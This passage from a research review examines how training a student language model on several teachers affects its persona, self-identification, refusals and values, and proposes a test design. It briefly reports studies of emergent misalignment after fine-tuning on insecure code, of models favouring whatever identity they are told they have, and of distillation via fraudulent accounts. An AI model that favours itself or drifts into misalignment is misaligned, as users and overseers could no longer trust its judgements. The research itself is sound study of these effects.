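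| Tian and colleagues | Teachers' gradients on the same answers oppose each other | 24–40% of mathematics batches, 46–76% of medical batches | Weakening opposed updates restores the medical score |

The medical teacher's origin may be part of the problem, because the mathematics and code teachers were built on Qwen3-4B, like the student, and the medical teacher was not. A smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, shares a starting model with none of the three. Combining the medical and mathematics teachers still reduced its medical score, from 35.7 to 31.2 per cent, but did not harm its mathematics score. A mismatch between teacher and student is therefore not enough to cause the problem. But the medical teacher also differs in origin from the other two teachers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the teacher's origin. Testing a medical teacher trained from Qwen3-4B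 would separate them.

Teachers from different companies, with different characters, are presumably more like the medical case than like Gao and colleagues' specialists, which all came from one starting model. If so, the low rate of conflict among those specialists is weak evidence of how often teachers from different companies would conflict.

### Short answers and the training budget

Gao and colleagues concluded that the main problem was how training effort was divided among the subjects. They identified three causes, which were that answers differ greatly in length, the student approaches some teachers faster than others, and scores go out of date when the student is updated several times on the same answers. Instruction-following answers averaged 409 tokens, while mathematics and code answers averaged about 10,500. The loss gave every token equal weight, so instruction following, with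 20 per cent of the prompts but only 1 per cent of the tokens, received little of the total weight. Giving each subject a third of the weight raised the overall average by 1.17 points, almost all of it from instruction following. With corrections for the other two causes and more updates per batch, the student reached 31.2 per cent, close to the 31.6 per cent of the three separate students.

These corrections did not transfer reliably to Tian and colleagues' experiments. They raised the medical score from 40.8 to 47.3 per cent with code and medicine, but lowered it from 41.0 to 38.8 per cent with all three subjects.

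Answer length matters for persona because refusals and statements of identity are short. Suppose a tenth of the prompts go to a safety teacher, the answers to them average 150 tokens, and all other answers average 10,500. If every token has equal weight, the safety teacher gets less than 0.2 per cent of the training signal. Xiaomi and Ma et al. both publish formulas that average the scores within each answer first, which would give it 10 per cent. The choice of weighting could therefore determine whether the safety teacher has any noticeable influence, although nobody has measured this for refusals.

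### Choosing a teacher for each prompt

When teachers are unrelated, developers more often use their written answers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, describe a method called PerSyn that picks a teacher for each prompt from 19 models for general instructions or 15 for mathematics. They first collect answers from every teacher to 2,500 prompts and rate each answer for a particular student:

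rating = 0.6 · quality + 0.4 · learnability

For general instructions, quality is the score from a reward model, which is trained to judge answers. For mathematics, it is whether the answer is correct. Learnability is the average log-probability that the student gives the answer's tokens before training. A small model, the router, learns from these ratings to predict the best teacher from the prompt alone. Each teacher then answers only the prompts the router assigns to it.

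After this training, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 58.1 per cent across six tests, against 55.4 per cent with the strongest single teacher. A single teacher chosen to suit the student brought it to 57.2 per cent, only 0.9 points lower than the combined training. The router sent more than 95 per cent of prompts to smaller teachers. Of the six tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring values, because it checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The student scored 55.1 per cent on it, compared with 51.2 per cent under the strongest teacher, but the test does not measure refusals or which of its teachers the student resembled.

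In PerSyn, a router chooses the teacher for each prompt, so the prompt itself is a cue to the source of the answer. If the teachers differ in character, the mixture formula predicts that the student's persona will vary with the prompt wherever the student can learn which prompts go to which teacher. The router's learnability term makes large changes in persona less likely, since it favours answers that already sound like the student. For general instructions, the router sent Qwen2.5-3B more answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct than from the far larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. When teachers disagree about whether to refuse, the reward model may also determine which behaviour the student is trained on, without anyone intending it to. If it rates refusals of lock-picking questions above answers that explain how to do it, the router will learn to send such questions to teachers that refuse.

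### Merging several explanations into one

Developers can also show the student every teacher's answer to the same question. Jin, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, using multiple-choice questions and small FLAN-T5 students. They used TinyLLM, an existing method that trains the student on the correct choice and adds a separate loss term for each teacher's explanation. The students' accuracy declined as the researchers added teachers, and the researchers attribute this to conflicting explanations.

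They then compared five ways of giving the student one explanation per question. One uses a large model to merge all the explanations, and the other four select a single teacher's explanation. The table gives average accuracy on four datasets with four teachers, using the best selection method for each student.

| Training data | 77M student | 248M student | 783M student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher explanations | 43.5% | 53.1% | 63.2% |
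| All four explanations | 42.4% | 52.8% | 62.5% |
| One merged explanation | 42.0% | 53.4% | 63.3% |
| One selected explanation | 45.7% | 56.7% | 67.6% |

Every student did slightly worse with explanations from four teachers than with none, and merging the explanations made little difference. Selecting among them worked clearly better. Conflict between the teachers is one possible reason, but the teachers' accuracy ranged from 49 to 68 per cent, so selection may have helped mainly by avoiding the weaker ones.

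Jin and colleagues measured only accuracy. For a chat model, merging would probably make the style of the training data more uniform, because one model writes all of it. The style would be the merging model's own rather than an average of the teachers' styles. The student might also pick up the merging model's values, since Tang and Yen found that a model that rewrote a teacher's answers influenced the student's attitude to risk. If one teacher refuses while another answers in full, the merging model's output determines what the student will learn to do.

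### Setting a character after the teachers are combined

A developer could leave these differences in place during distillation and then train the finished student on a chosen name, style and set of values. Neither Xiaomi nor Ma and colleagues trained their models further after distillation, so they did not measure the effect of such a final stage. NVIDIA includes identity examples in its broader post-training data, but the July experiment on names did not compare Nemotron models with versions trained without those examples.

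Later training may not erase the traits a student learned from its teachers. In Tang and Yen's experiment, general safety training narrowed the gap between students of different teachers but did not close it. Character training may also need to cover every subject that had its own teacher, because examples from casual conversation might not change how the student behaves in code reviews.

Setting the character in the first stage, before the specialists are trained separately, would give all the teachers the same starting point. The developer would then have to check that reinforcement learning had not made their characters diverge. This check matters more if the process repeats. Ma and colleagues used their finished student as the starting model for new mathematics and instruction-following specialists, and distilling these specialists raised the student's score from 0.937 to 0.986. Any change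 of character in the first round would also have passed to both new teachers.

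## What released models say about who they are

Anyone with access to a released model can ask who made it, so outsiders check self-identification more often than any other part of a persona. Many models occasionally name the wrong company, and some name several. A model trained on data from several teachers might well do this. But developers rarely publish a full list of a model's teachers, so outsiders cannot trace a wrong name to a particular teacher from these answers, and can only infer how learning from several teachers affects a model.

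### Early attempts to measure distillation from outside

Wrong names were already common in 2024. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of 27 models misidentified themselves. It also described earlier cases in which Google's Gemini-Pro claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin, and a model from the Chinese company iFlytek sent a user to OpenAI's developer pages, which iFlytek attributed to widely shared training data. Because the seven models' outputs differed statistically from those of other models, the paper attributed the errors to hallucination and ruled out copying. This comparison can show that a model is not another company's product under a new name, but it cannot rule out distillation, because a model trained on some of ChatGPT's text would still differ from ChatGPT in most of its output.

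*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposed two measures of how much a model had learned from others. For the first, an automated tool repeatedly rewrote questions about a model's origins, reusing the versions that drew false answers. Its strict score is the share of attempts in which the model claimed to be another known model. Of the eight models compared, GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao-Pro gave almost none. DeepSeek-V3's strict score was 25 per cent. Counting only answers to questions without identity-related keywords reduced it to 7 per cent, so some of the questions may have suggested the wrong name.

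Lee and colleagues also compared base models with the finished versions:

| Model | Strict score, base model | Strict score, after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

They conclude that base models show more distillation than the finished models. But the finished models are built on the base models, and post-training is unlikely to have erased what the base models learned from other models' text. A simpler explanation is that post-training taught the Qwen models their own name.

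The second measure has a judge model rate, from 1 to 5, how similar a model's answers are to GPT-4o's in content, logic and style. This rating can't reliably separate imitation from agreement, because correct solutions to the same problem tend to look alike regardless of the teacher model. On mathematics problems, an earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.31, lower than Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which both scored 4.40.

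### Indirect questions over several turns

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 newer models with 12 hand-written prompts, three of which included images. Most of the prompts hid a question about the model's name, developer or country inside something such as a story or a puzzle. If the model evaded the question, another model asked up to three follow-up questions, each more direct than the last. The study ran ten separate conversations from each prompt, for a total of 120 per model, or 90 for models that cannot read images. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether the model had named itself correctly, claimed a wrong identity directly, claimed one indirectly (as a guess or within a fiction) or never given a clear answer.

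The rate of direct misidentification ranged from 0 per cent for Grok-4.1-fast to 82 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5. The table shows four models with high rates and the successors of two of them. Some figures in the last column are averages of the published rates for each prompt.

| Model | Wrong identity, stated directly | Wrong identity, direct or indirect |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 82% | 96% |
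| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74% | 92% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 66% | 81% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 11% | 13% |

Krishna and Jain checked some of their automated judge's verdicts by hand and found that it did not consistently separate direct from indirect claims. They collected no human labels for the rest. This makes the first column of figures less reliable, but confusing the two kinds of claim would not affect the second column, which shows equally steep falls between versions of Kimi and Qwen. The judge's instructions also inflate both columns somewhat, because they required it to count a direct error whenever a model gave both its right name and a wrong one in the same conversation.

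The declines may come from stronger identity training, as Krishna and Jain suggest, though they did not test this. Qwen3.6-Plus could have had the same teachers as Qwen3.5-Plus but more training examples that give its own name.

Each prompt opened ten conversations, so the results also give some idea of when the wrong names appear. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 directly misidentified themselves on the same five prompts, in 40 to 100 per cent of conversations, and never on the other seven. This pattern is consistent with a context-dependent persona, at least for self-identification. On eight of its nine prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2 directly claimed a wrong identity in some but not all of the ten conversations, which looks more like response-to-response switching. However, the conversations were not exact repeats, because the follow-up questions varied, and a conversation without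 a direct error may have ended in a guess or an evasion instead of the right name.

In a shorter run with five models, Krishna and Jain looked at which companies the models named. Qwen3.6-Plus and Seed-2.0-Lite mostly named OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax-M2.7 and Mistral Medium 3.5 named a more varied set of developers.

### Different names in different languages

The language of a question can change a model's answer even when the question is direct. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a post from March 2026, describes a survey of 102 models in English and Chinese, with no system prompt. More than a third named another model at least once. In Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified itself as ChatGPT when asked its name, and named DeepSeek as its developer when asked about its company. The researcher behind the July experiment on names mentions that Kimi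 K3 sometimes calls itself Claude in English, but gives no rate.

A larger survey, *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, tested 190 models on eight short questions in eight languages, five times each. About 60 per cent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1 per cent of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while Qwen2.5 models gave none in Chinese but many in Korean, Russian and Spanish.

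Companies that host models can cause or hide such errors by adding their own instructions to a prompt, so the survey excluded hosts that added text. It also put the questions to Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's own service, and the error rates were about the same as through the intermediary. But Opus 4.8 made significantly more errors on Google's cloud service, so the host can affect the error rate even when it adds no text.

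The largest differences between languages appear in ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, which presents the vendor's undated measurements of 48 models in ten languages. Tencent's hy3-preview identified itself correctly in 98 per cent of answers in simplified Chinese and 1 per cent in French. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 67 per cent of the time in simplified Chinese and 99 per cent in traditional Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified itself correctly every time in Chinese, but not in French, German or Russian. Its claim to come from DeepSeek may therefore depend on the wording of the question.

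The language of a conversation could act as a cue to which model wrote the text. The larger survey's explanation is that AI-written Chinese text in pre-training data is more likely to come from DeepSeek, so a model continuing a Chinese conversation is more likely to give DeepSeek's name. Identity training that covers only a few languages would produce a similar pattern, and this seems the better explanation for hy3-preview and the Qwen2.5 models, which identified themselves reliably in their developers' own language.

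### The dispute over distillation

Models that misidentify themselves attract attention partly because American and Chinese developers are in a dispute over distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot (the developer of Kimi) and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic called distillation itself legitimate but objected that the companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier*, 2026).

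China's commerce ministry replied that such accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, translation published by Georgetown University's CSET). According to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip*, Chinese officials who met American counterparts in July defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation.

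Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, some of which openly describe distillation. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B. Documents like these contain the teachers' names and the number of examples, which cannot be established from a model's answers about itself. Anthropic's figure of 16 million exchanges reveals less about any one model because it does not show how much of that text was used for training.

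The names that Kimi models give fit the accusation against Moonshot. In the 190-model survey, 95 to 100 per cent of the wrong names from Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 were Claude. But a consistent wrong name can also come from pre-training. In the July experiment, OLMo-3-32B often called itself GPT after fine-tuning only on human-written text. If a wrong name proved distillation, the fact that Claude Sonnet 4.6 has called itself ChatGPT and DeepSeek would prove that Anthropic trained it on outputs from both.

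A correct name also proves little about a model's training data. Phi-4, which Lee and colleagues describe as designed for distillation from GPT, usually named Microsoft as its developer, alone or with OpenAI. They suspect that Microsoft curated the model's identity data. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro named its developer correctly in every answer ZenMux collected, but identity examples could easily produce that result whatever else was in the training data. Newer models are not always more accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash named its developer correctly in 97 per cent of its answers, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in only 8 per cent and named OpenAI in 77 per cent.

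### Counting names and counting teachers

The number of developers a model names may not reflect how many teachers it had. ZenMux's most scattered case is LongCat-2.5-preview, from the Chinese company Meituan. It named Anthropic in 41 per cent of answers, OpenAI in 12 per cent, Google in 10 per cent and itself in 10 per cent. It also named dozens of others, including Ford, Zoom and Lenovo, which are unlikely to have been its teachers. A model with no settled answer may produce the name of any company that sounds plausible. A model with ten teachers could also name only the one most familiar from pre-training.

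NVIDIA publishes many of the data sources for its Nemotron models, which allows a rough check of whether the wrong names models give reflect how much each teacher contributed. When Nemotron models in the 190-model survey gave a wrong name, it was mostly Qwen or ChatGPT. But in the training data for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the chat examples from GLM-5 and the mathematics from DeepSeek models far outnumber the identity and safety examples that Qwen and OpenAI models helped produce. If the surveyed Nemotron models had similar training, the names do not reflect how much each teacher contributed, but those models may have had a different mix of teachers.

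A model that gives different names in different conversations has an unstable self-description, but its values may still be stable. None of these surveys measured refusals or opinions alongside the names. The Qwen model that took on Claude's name in the July experiment kept its own positions on China. Conversely, a model trained to give the same name every time could still refuse a request in one conversation and grant it in the next.

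The name a model gives itself can still affect some of its judgements. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash that they were other models, and each then favoured the identity it had been given. The researchers chose these two partly because models that reason before answering were harder to mislead. Four such models gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials. A model that calls itself Claude in one conversation and Kimi in another might therefore compare the companies behind them differently each time, even if its other views stayed the same.

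## How to test a student for stable persona and values

Unlike someone surveying released models, a researcher who trains the students knows the teachers and can measure every part of a persona. The test described here uses two teachers that behave differently and a small open model as the student. Nobody has published a run of the whole test. Its parts come from studies of ordinary released models or of models fine-tuned on one source, so we can only infer how well they would work on a student of several teachers.

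### Which models to train

Teacher A, teacher B and people all answer the same 10,000 prompts. Most prompts are everyday questions, but some are borderline requests, because the teachers differ in their refusals and everyday questions lead to few of them. Every training set contains each prompt once, and the sets differ only in the source of the answers.

| Models | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
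| The student before training | 1 | Shows the habits it already had |
| Teachers A and B | 2 | Show the behaviour available to copy |
| Students of A alone and of B alone, three seeds each | 6 | Show how much of each teacher this student can learn |
| Human-data control, three seeds | 3 | Shows what fine-tuning does whoever wrote the answers |
| Pools with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of answers from A, assigned at random, three seeds each | 15 | Show how behaviour depends on A's share |
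| Pool with half the answers from A, split by topic, three seeds | 3 | Shows the effect of a source cue |

It is better to compare a student trained on many teachers with students trained on one teacher each than with the teachers themselves, because a student may copy only part of what its teacher does. Single-teacher students also show how much instability comes from fine-tuning alone. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o answered a 44-item personality questionnaire in the role of each of 100 characters, ten times per item. Its robustness score fell by 77 per cent after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 57 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code. A researcher who compared a many-teacher student only with the model before fine-tuning could easily blame the mixture of teachers for a loss that any one of them would have caused.

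The researcher can make another comparison without training another model, by drawing each response at random from the student of A or the student of B, in the same proportions as the pool. This mixture switches between personas by construction, so its scores show how a student that switches would score with the same prompts and the same judge. Assigning each prompt permanently to one of the two students gives a similar reference for a persona that depends on context.

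### Prompts on which the teachers disagree

The test measures four parts of a persona:

- **Style:** a classifier trained on the teachers' ordinary answers attributes the student's writing on neutral subjects.
- **Self-identification:** the student answers the 22 direct questions from the July experiment and some indirect ones like those in *STEMMA*.
- **Values:** the student responds to dilemmas in which two good aims conflict.
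- **Refusals:** a judge scores responses to borderline requests as refusals, partial answers or full answers.

For the refusal test, the researcher samples both teachers several times on a large set of candidate requests and keeps 200 that A almost always refuses and B almost always answers in full. The researcher then samples both teachers again on these requests, because the selection favours those where chance exaggerated the difference. Another 100 requests, on which the teachers agree, serve as a check. If the student is inconsistent on those too, its instability extends beyond requests on which the teachers disagree.

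The number of prompts matters more than the number of responses sampled for each. In the medical experiment by Narang and colleagues, 16 questions left one pooled student's interval 27.5 points wide. With 200 similar questions, it would be about 8 points wide. More responses to the same 16 questions would help much less if some questions lead to bad advice more often than others.

### Two students that refuse half the time

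Suppose two students each answer the 200 disputed requests eight times at temperature 1, and each refuses half the time overall. The first has a 50 per cent chance of refusing any request, while the second always refuses 100 of them and never refuses the other 100. This difference shows up only in the refusal rates for individual requests.

The first student's averages differ between requests only by chance, so their variance is 0.5 × 0.5 / 8, or about 0.03. The second student's averages are all 0 or 1, which is 0.5 away from the overall mean, so their variance is 0.25. With 200 requests, chance would normally move the first student's variance by no more than 0.006, so the two students are easy to tell apart.

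Most real students will fall somewhere between. If V is the variance of the request averages, r the overall refusal rate and n the number of samples per request, the variance that reflects real differences between requests is

σ² = [n · V − r(1 − r)] / (n − 1)

Dividing σ² by r(1 − r) gives an index that is 0 for a student equally likely to refuse every request and 1 for a student that always refuses some requests and never refuses the rest. A student that refuses half the requests 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time has a V of about 0.17 and an index of 0.64.

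A high index on requests that A refuses and B answers means that the student behaves like A on some and like B on others. A high index would mean little on an ordinary mixture of prompts, since any sensible model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones. In the pool split by topic, the topic should predict whether the student behaves like A or B. If the index is also high after random assignment, the student is separating the requests by a criterion of its own, perhaps refusing those that sound more dangerous.

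*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured refusals in much this way, though not in students with known teachers. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each responded to 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of requests received more than one label.

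Larsen's stability index is the share of the 20 responses to a request that carry the most common label. The four models averaged between 0.938 and 0.965. A student that switched evenly between imitating a teacher that always refuses and one that always answers would average about 0.59, low enough to be detected. But a context-dependent student would score a perfect 1 because it responds consistently to each request. Detecting it requires measuring the variance between requests.

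Ordinary models are also least consistent when the right response is unclear. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen found an average stability of 0.568 for requests involving copyright and 0.990 for requests involving self-harm. Teachers probably disagree on the same kinds of unclear request, so even a student of one teacher is likely to be somewhat inconsistent on the 200 disputed requests. Inconsistency is evidence of a conflict between teachers only if it exceeds the level found in a single-teacher student.

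### What partial answers add

A judge with only two labels can make a blend look like switching. If a student gives a partial answer every time and the judge calls half of these refusals more or less at random, the student appears to refuse half the time with a variance of 0.03, exactly like the switching student. Scoring refusals as 1, partial answers as 0.5 and full answers as 0 separates them:

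| Student | Refusals / partial / full | Variance within a request | Variance between requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0 / 100 / 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Response-to-response switching | 50 / 0 / 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Context-dependent | 50 / 0 / 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

The table leaves out sampling error and assumes that teachers never give partial answers, though real ones do. Larsen's judge classified 14.4 per cent of Gemma 3 12B's responses as partial. But a pure mixture of two teachers can't give partial answers more often than the teacher that gives more of them. If the pooled student gives partial answers more often than both single-teacher students and the human-data control, it has learned a compromise that neither teacher's data would have taught it alone.

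The test for linked traits also works here. The student writes a short neutral passage and responds to a disputed request in the same conversation. Suppose teacher A refuses the request, teacher B answers it in full, and the style classifier is right 80 per cent of the time. If the student switches between the teachers' whole personas from one conversation to the next, the classifier should attribute the passage to A in 80 per cent of the conversations with a refusal and 20 per cent of those with a full answer.

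### Unequal shares and majority rule

A pool with equal shares has no majority, so it cannot reveal a majority-dominated persona. The pools with 10 to 90 per cent of answers from A can. The researcher first places each pooled student between the two single-teacher students:

m = (r − r_B) / (r_A − r_B)

Here r is the pooled student's refusal rate, and r_A and r_B are the rates of the students of A alone and B alone. An m of 0 means that the student refuses as often as B's student, and an m of 1 means as often as A's. If w is A's share of the data, the researcher then fits

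ln[m / (1 − m)] = a + k · ln[w / (1 − w)]

With a = 0 and k = 1, each teacher influences the student in proportion to its share of the data. A larger k gives the majority teacher more influence than its share.

| A's share of the data | m if k = 1 | m if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 93% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% |

The other constant, a, measures any advantage that one teacher has whatever its share of the pool, for example because the student already resembled it. Results from Tang and Yen's pools hint at such an advantage for the unmodified teacher. A researcher who tested only a pool with 70 per cent of its data from teacher A could not tell whether the student favoured A itself or whichever teacher supplied the majority.

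Temperature has to stay at 1 for this measurement, because lower settings exaggerate the majority. At 0.5, k can double.

### Changing the wording, language and settings

A stable persona should stay the same when test conditions change in ways that don't alter what the user wants. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for personality tests, varies temperature, instructions, the wording of questions, and the wording and order of answer options, with three versions of each. A test of a student trained on several teachers also needs to vary the language, system prompt and conversation length.

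Testing every combination of three wordings, three languages, two system prompts, two conversation lengths and two temperatures takes 72 conditions. With 300 requests and eight samples per request, that is 172,800 responses per model. Changing one factor at a time takes eight conditions and 19,200 responses. The smaller design misses effects that depend on a combination of factors, such as a language that matters only in long conversations, but a researcher can add any combinations they suspect matter.

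A test of how paraphrasing affects a student's answers should also rerun the original prompts, because some answers change even when the wording doesn't. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested three frontier models on medical decisions that depended on values. Paraphrasing the cases changed fewer than 9 per cent of the decisions on average, and rerunning the original cases changed 3 per cent, so the new wording accounts for about 6 points at most. For a student of several teachers, some paraphrases should change wording that the student may associate with a particular teacher. The researcher could phrase the lock-picking request first in the language of security and then in the language of home repair, and compare the change in refusals with the change in each single-teacher student.

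A test in several languages needs several wordings in each. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models a political questionnaire in English and Spanish. GPT-3.5's economic score differed between the languages by 2.125 points with the official wording and by only 0.031 with a paraphrase. But four of the five models showed a robust economic shift between languages in the same direction with the paraphrase, compared with one with the official wording.

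A real difference in a student's behavior between languages may not come from its having different teachers. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found that models ranked moral concerns similarly across language conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but judged the same stories more leniently in Chinese. A student that refuses less in Chinese may be applying the same priorities less strictly. If the students trained only on teacher A and only on teacher B also refuse less in Chinese, then combining the two teachers' data did not cause the difference.

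Researchers should test the student with no system prompt, with a neutral one, and with any that accompanied only one teacher's answers in training. The experiments with user names give good reason to expect that a trait can stay hidden until its cue appears.

The researcher should test the student both at the temperature users will get and at temperature 1. In Larsen's results, Llama-3.1-8B gave inconsistent responses across five seeds on 5.1 per cent of requests with random sampling off and on 23.6 per cent at temperature 1.

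### Choosing value dilemmas

Most value tests were not built to tell one developer's model from another's. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) gave ten models 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on requests for advice on Reddit. Each option expressed one of ten values, such as security or achievement, and a model's profile was how often it chose each value. The profiles correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, whether American or Chinese. If two teachers have nearly the same profile, a student's profile cannot show which teacher the student resembles.

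*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) found far more disagreement by using model-written user requests that set two values against each other. In one, a manager about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from four companies responded to more than 300,000 requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), then matched each model's response to a point on the scale. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

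The two findings are compatible because Huang and colleagues' profiles add up thousands of choices, and two models can choose each value equally often overall while disagreeing about many individual cases. The researcher should therefore compare the student with its teachers on each dilemma separately, using dilemmas where the teachers' average scores differ by at least 3 points. If teacher A averages 1 and teacher B averages 5, a student that blends them should score about 3 each time, while a student that switches between them should score 1 on some attempts and 5 on others. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement between models, not between repeated answers from the same model, so the repeated sampling would be new.

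Testing a student's values requires observing its choices, because its answers to questions about its values may not predict them well. In Huang and colleagues' study, models' scores on a standard values questionnaire had a correlation of only about 0.3 with their choices in the study's scenarios. Rewording the instructions changed the questionnaire scores by 9.3 per cent on average, compared with 2.5 per cent for the choices. The gap between questionnaire scores and choices also appears in people, for whom the correlation was 0.4.

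The size of the gap between a model's stated and enacted values depends on which answers a test allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values 24 models stated with those they acted on in dilemmas. When the models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to abstract comparisons, they did so at least 48 per cent of the time. Excluding those answers raised the correlation between stated and enacted values from about 0.2 to 0.7 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. When the models could also give such answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few clear choices remained.

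Forced choices can make a student of several teachers appear to switch between them. A student that would have answered "it depends" must pick a side, and may pick a different one each time. The test should allow "it depends" and count it separately, as it does with partial answers to borderline requests. Tests such as the harm-avoidance benchmark that Tang and Yen used are still useful for choices under pressure to meet a goal, but they too record what a model selects from a list, not what it would do with real tools.

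### Why personality questionnaires are a weak measure

Personality questionnaires are cheap and produce tidy profiles, but much of what they measure in language models is not personality. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated a model's apparent trait from its habit of choosing one end of the scale. They used pairs of statements with opposite meanings. On a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3,

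trait = 3 + (average on direct items − average on reversed items) / 2

bias = (average on direct items + average on reversed items) / 2 − 3

Suppose a student gives a 4 to "I worry about things". If it gives a 2 to "I keep my cool", its trait score is 4 and its bias is 0, so it describes a fairly anxious character. If it gives a 4 to both, its trait score is 3 and its bias is 1, so it tends to agree whatever the item says. A questionnaire without reversed items would score the student as equally anxious in both cases.

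Across 56 models, bias of this kind accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models on the five main personality traits, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people. Five models answered all 300 items with the same number. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested 244 models with a questionnaire adapted for them and found that differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in scores. Such a test is unlikely to show which teacher a student resembles.

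The scores also vary with irrelevant changes, such as the order of the questions. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 25 open models in 250 different orders with random sampling turned off. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on five-point scales. Letting a model reason before it answered generally made its answers more variable. Keeping earlier questions in the conversation made large models' answers less variable and small models' answers much more variable. Newer models may do better, but a single run of a questionnaire on one student and one teacher is still weak evidence of a difference between them.

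### Looking for teachers inside the network

If a student refuses half the time, its activations might show whether it has one compromise persona or two competing ones, which behavioural tests can't show. Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 and showed that they can be used to detect changes in behaviour caused by fine-tuning (recounted in Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, *The Assistant Axis*, 2026). To find the vector for a trait such as flattery, a researcher instructs the model to show the trait, then to avoid it, and subtracts the average activations in the second case from those in the first.

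The method does not work for every trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* applied it to 53 traits in two open models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any "evil" examples, which left the method with no examples of the trait to subtract from. A vector taken from a fine-tuned version of the same model did bring the trait out, so a failed extraction does not show that a student lacks the trait. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were already strong in both models, so adding their vectors changed little.

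Vectors taken from different companies' teachers would not fit the student's network, but the researcher could use the single-teacher students instead, because they share a starting model with the pooled student. Subtracting the average activations of B's student from those of A's student would give a line from B to A, on which the researcher could place each of the pooled student's responses. Repeated responses to one request would cluster near the middle if the student had an intermediate state, or near both ends if it switched between the two.

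No one has tried this, and the result would need to be checked against the student's behaviour. If Bigelow and colleagues are right, a halfway position could mean that the student shows a full persona half the time. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also cautions that the vectors summarise what a network represents but do not fully explain how it produces the behaviour.

### Drift in long conversations

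Lu and colleagues used activations to measure how far a model moves from its usual character during a conversation. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the default assistant's average to get a direction they call the *Assistant Axis*.

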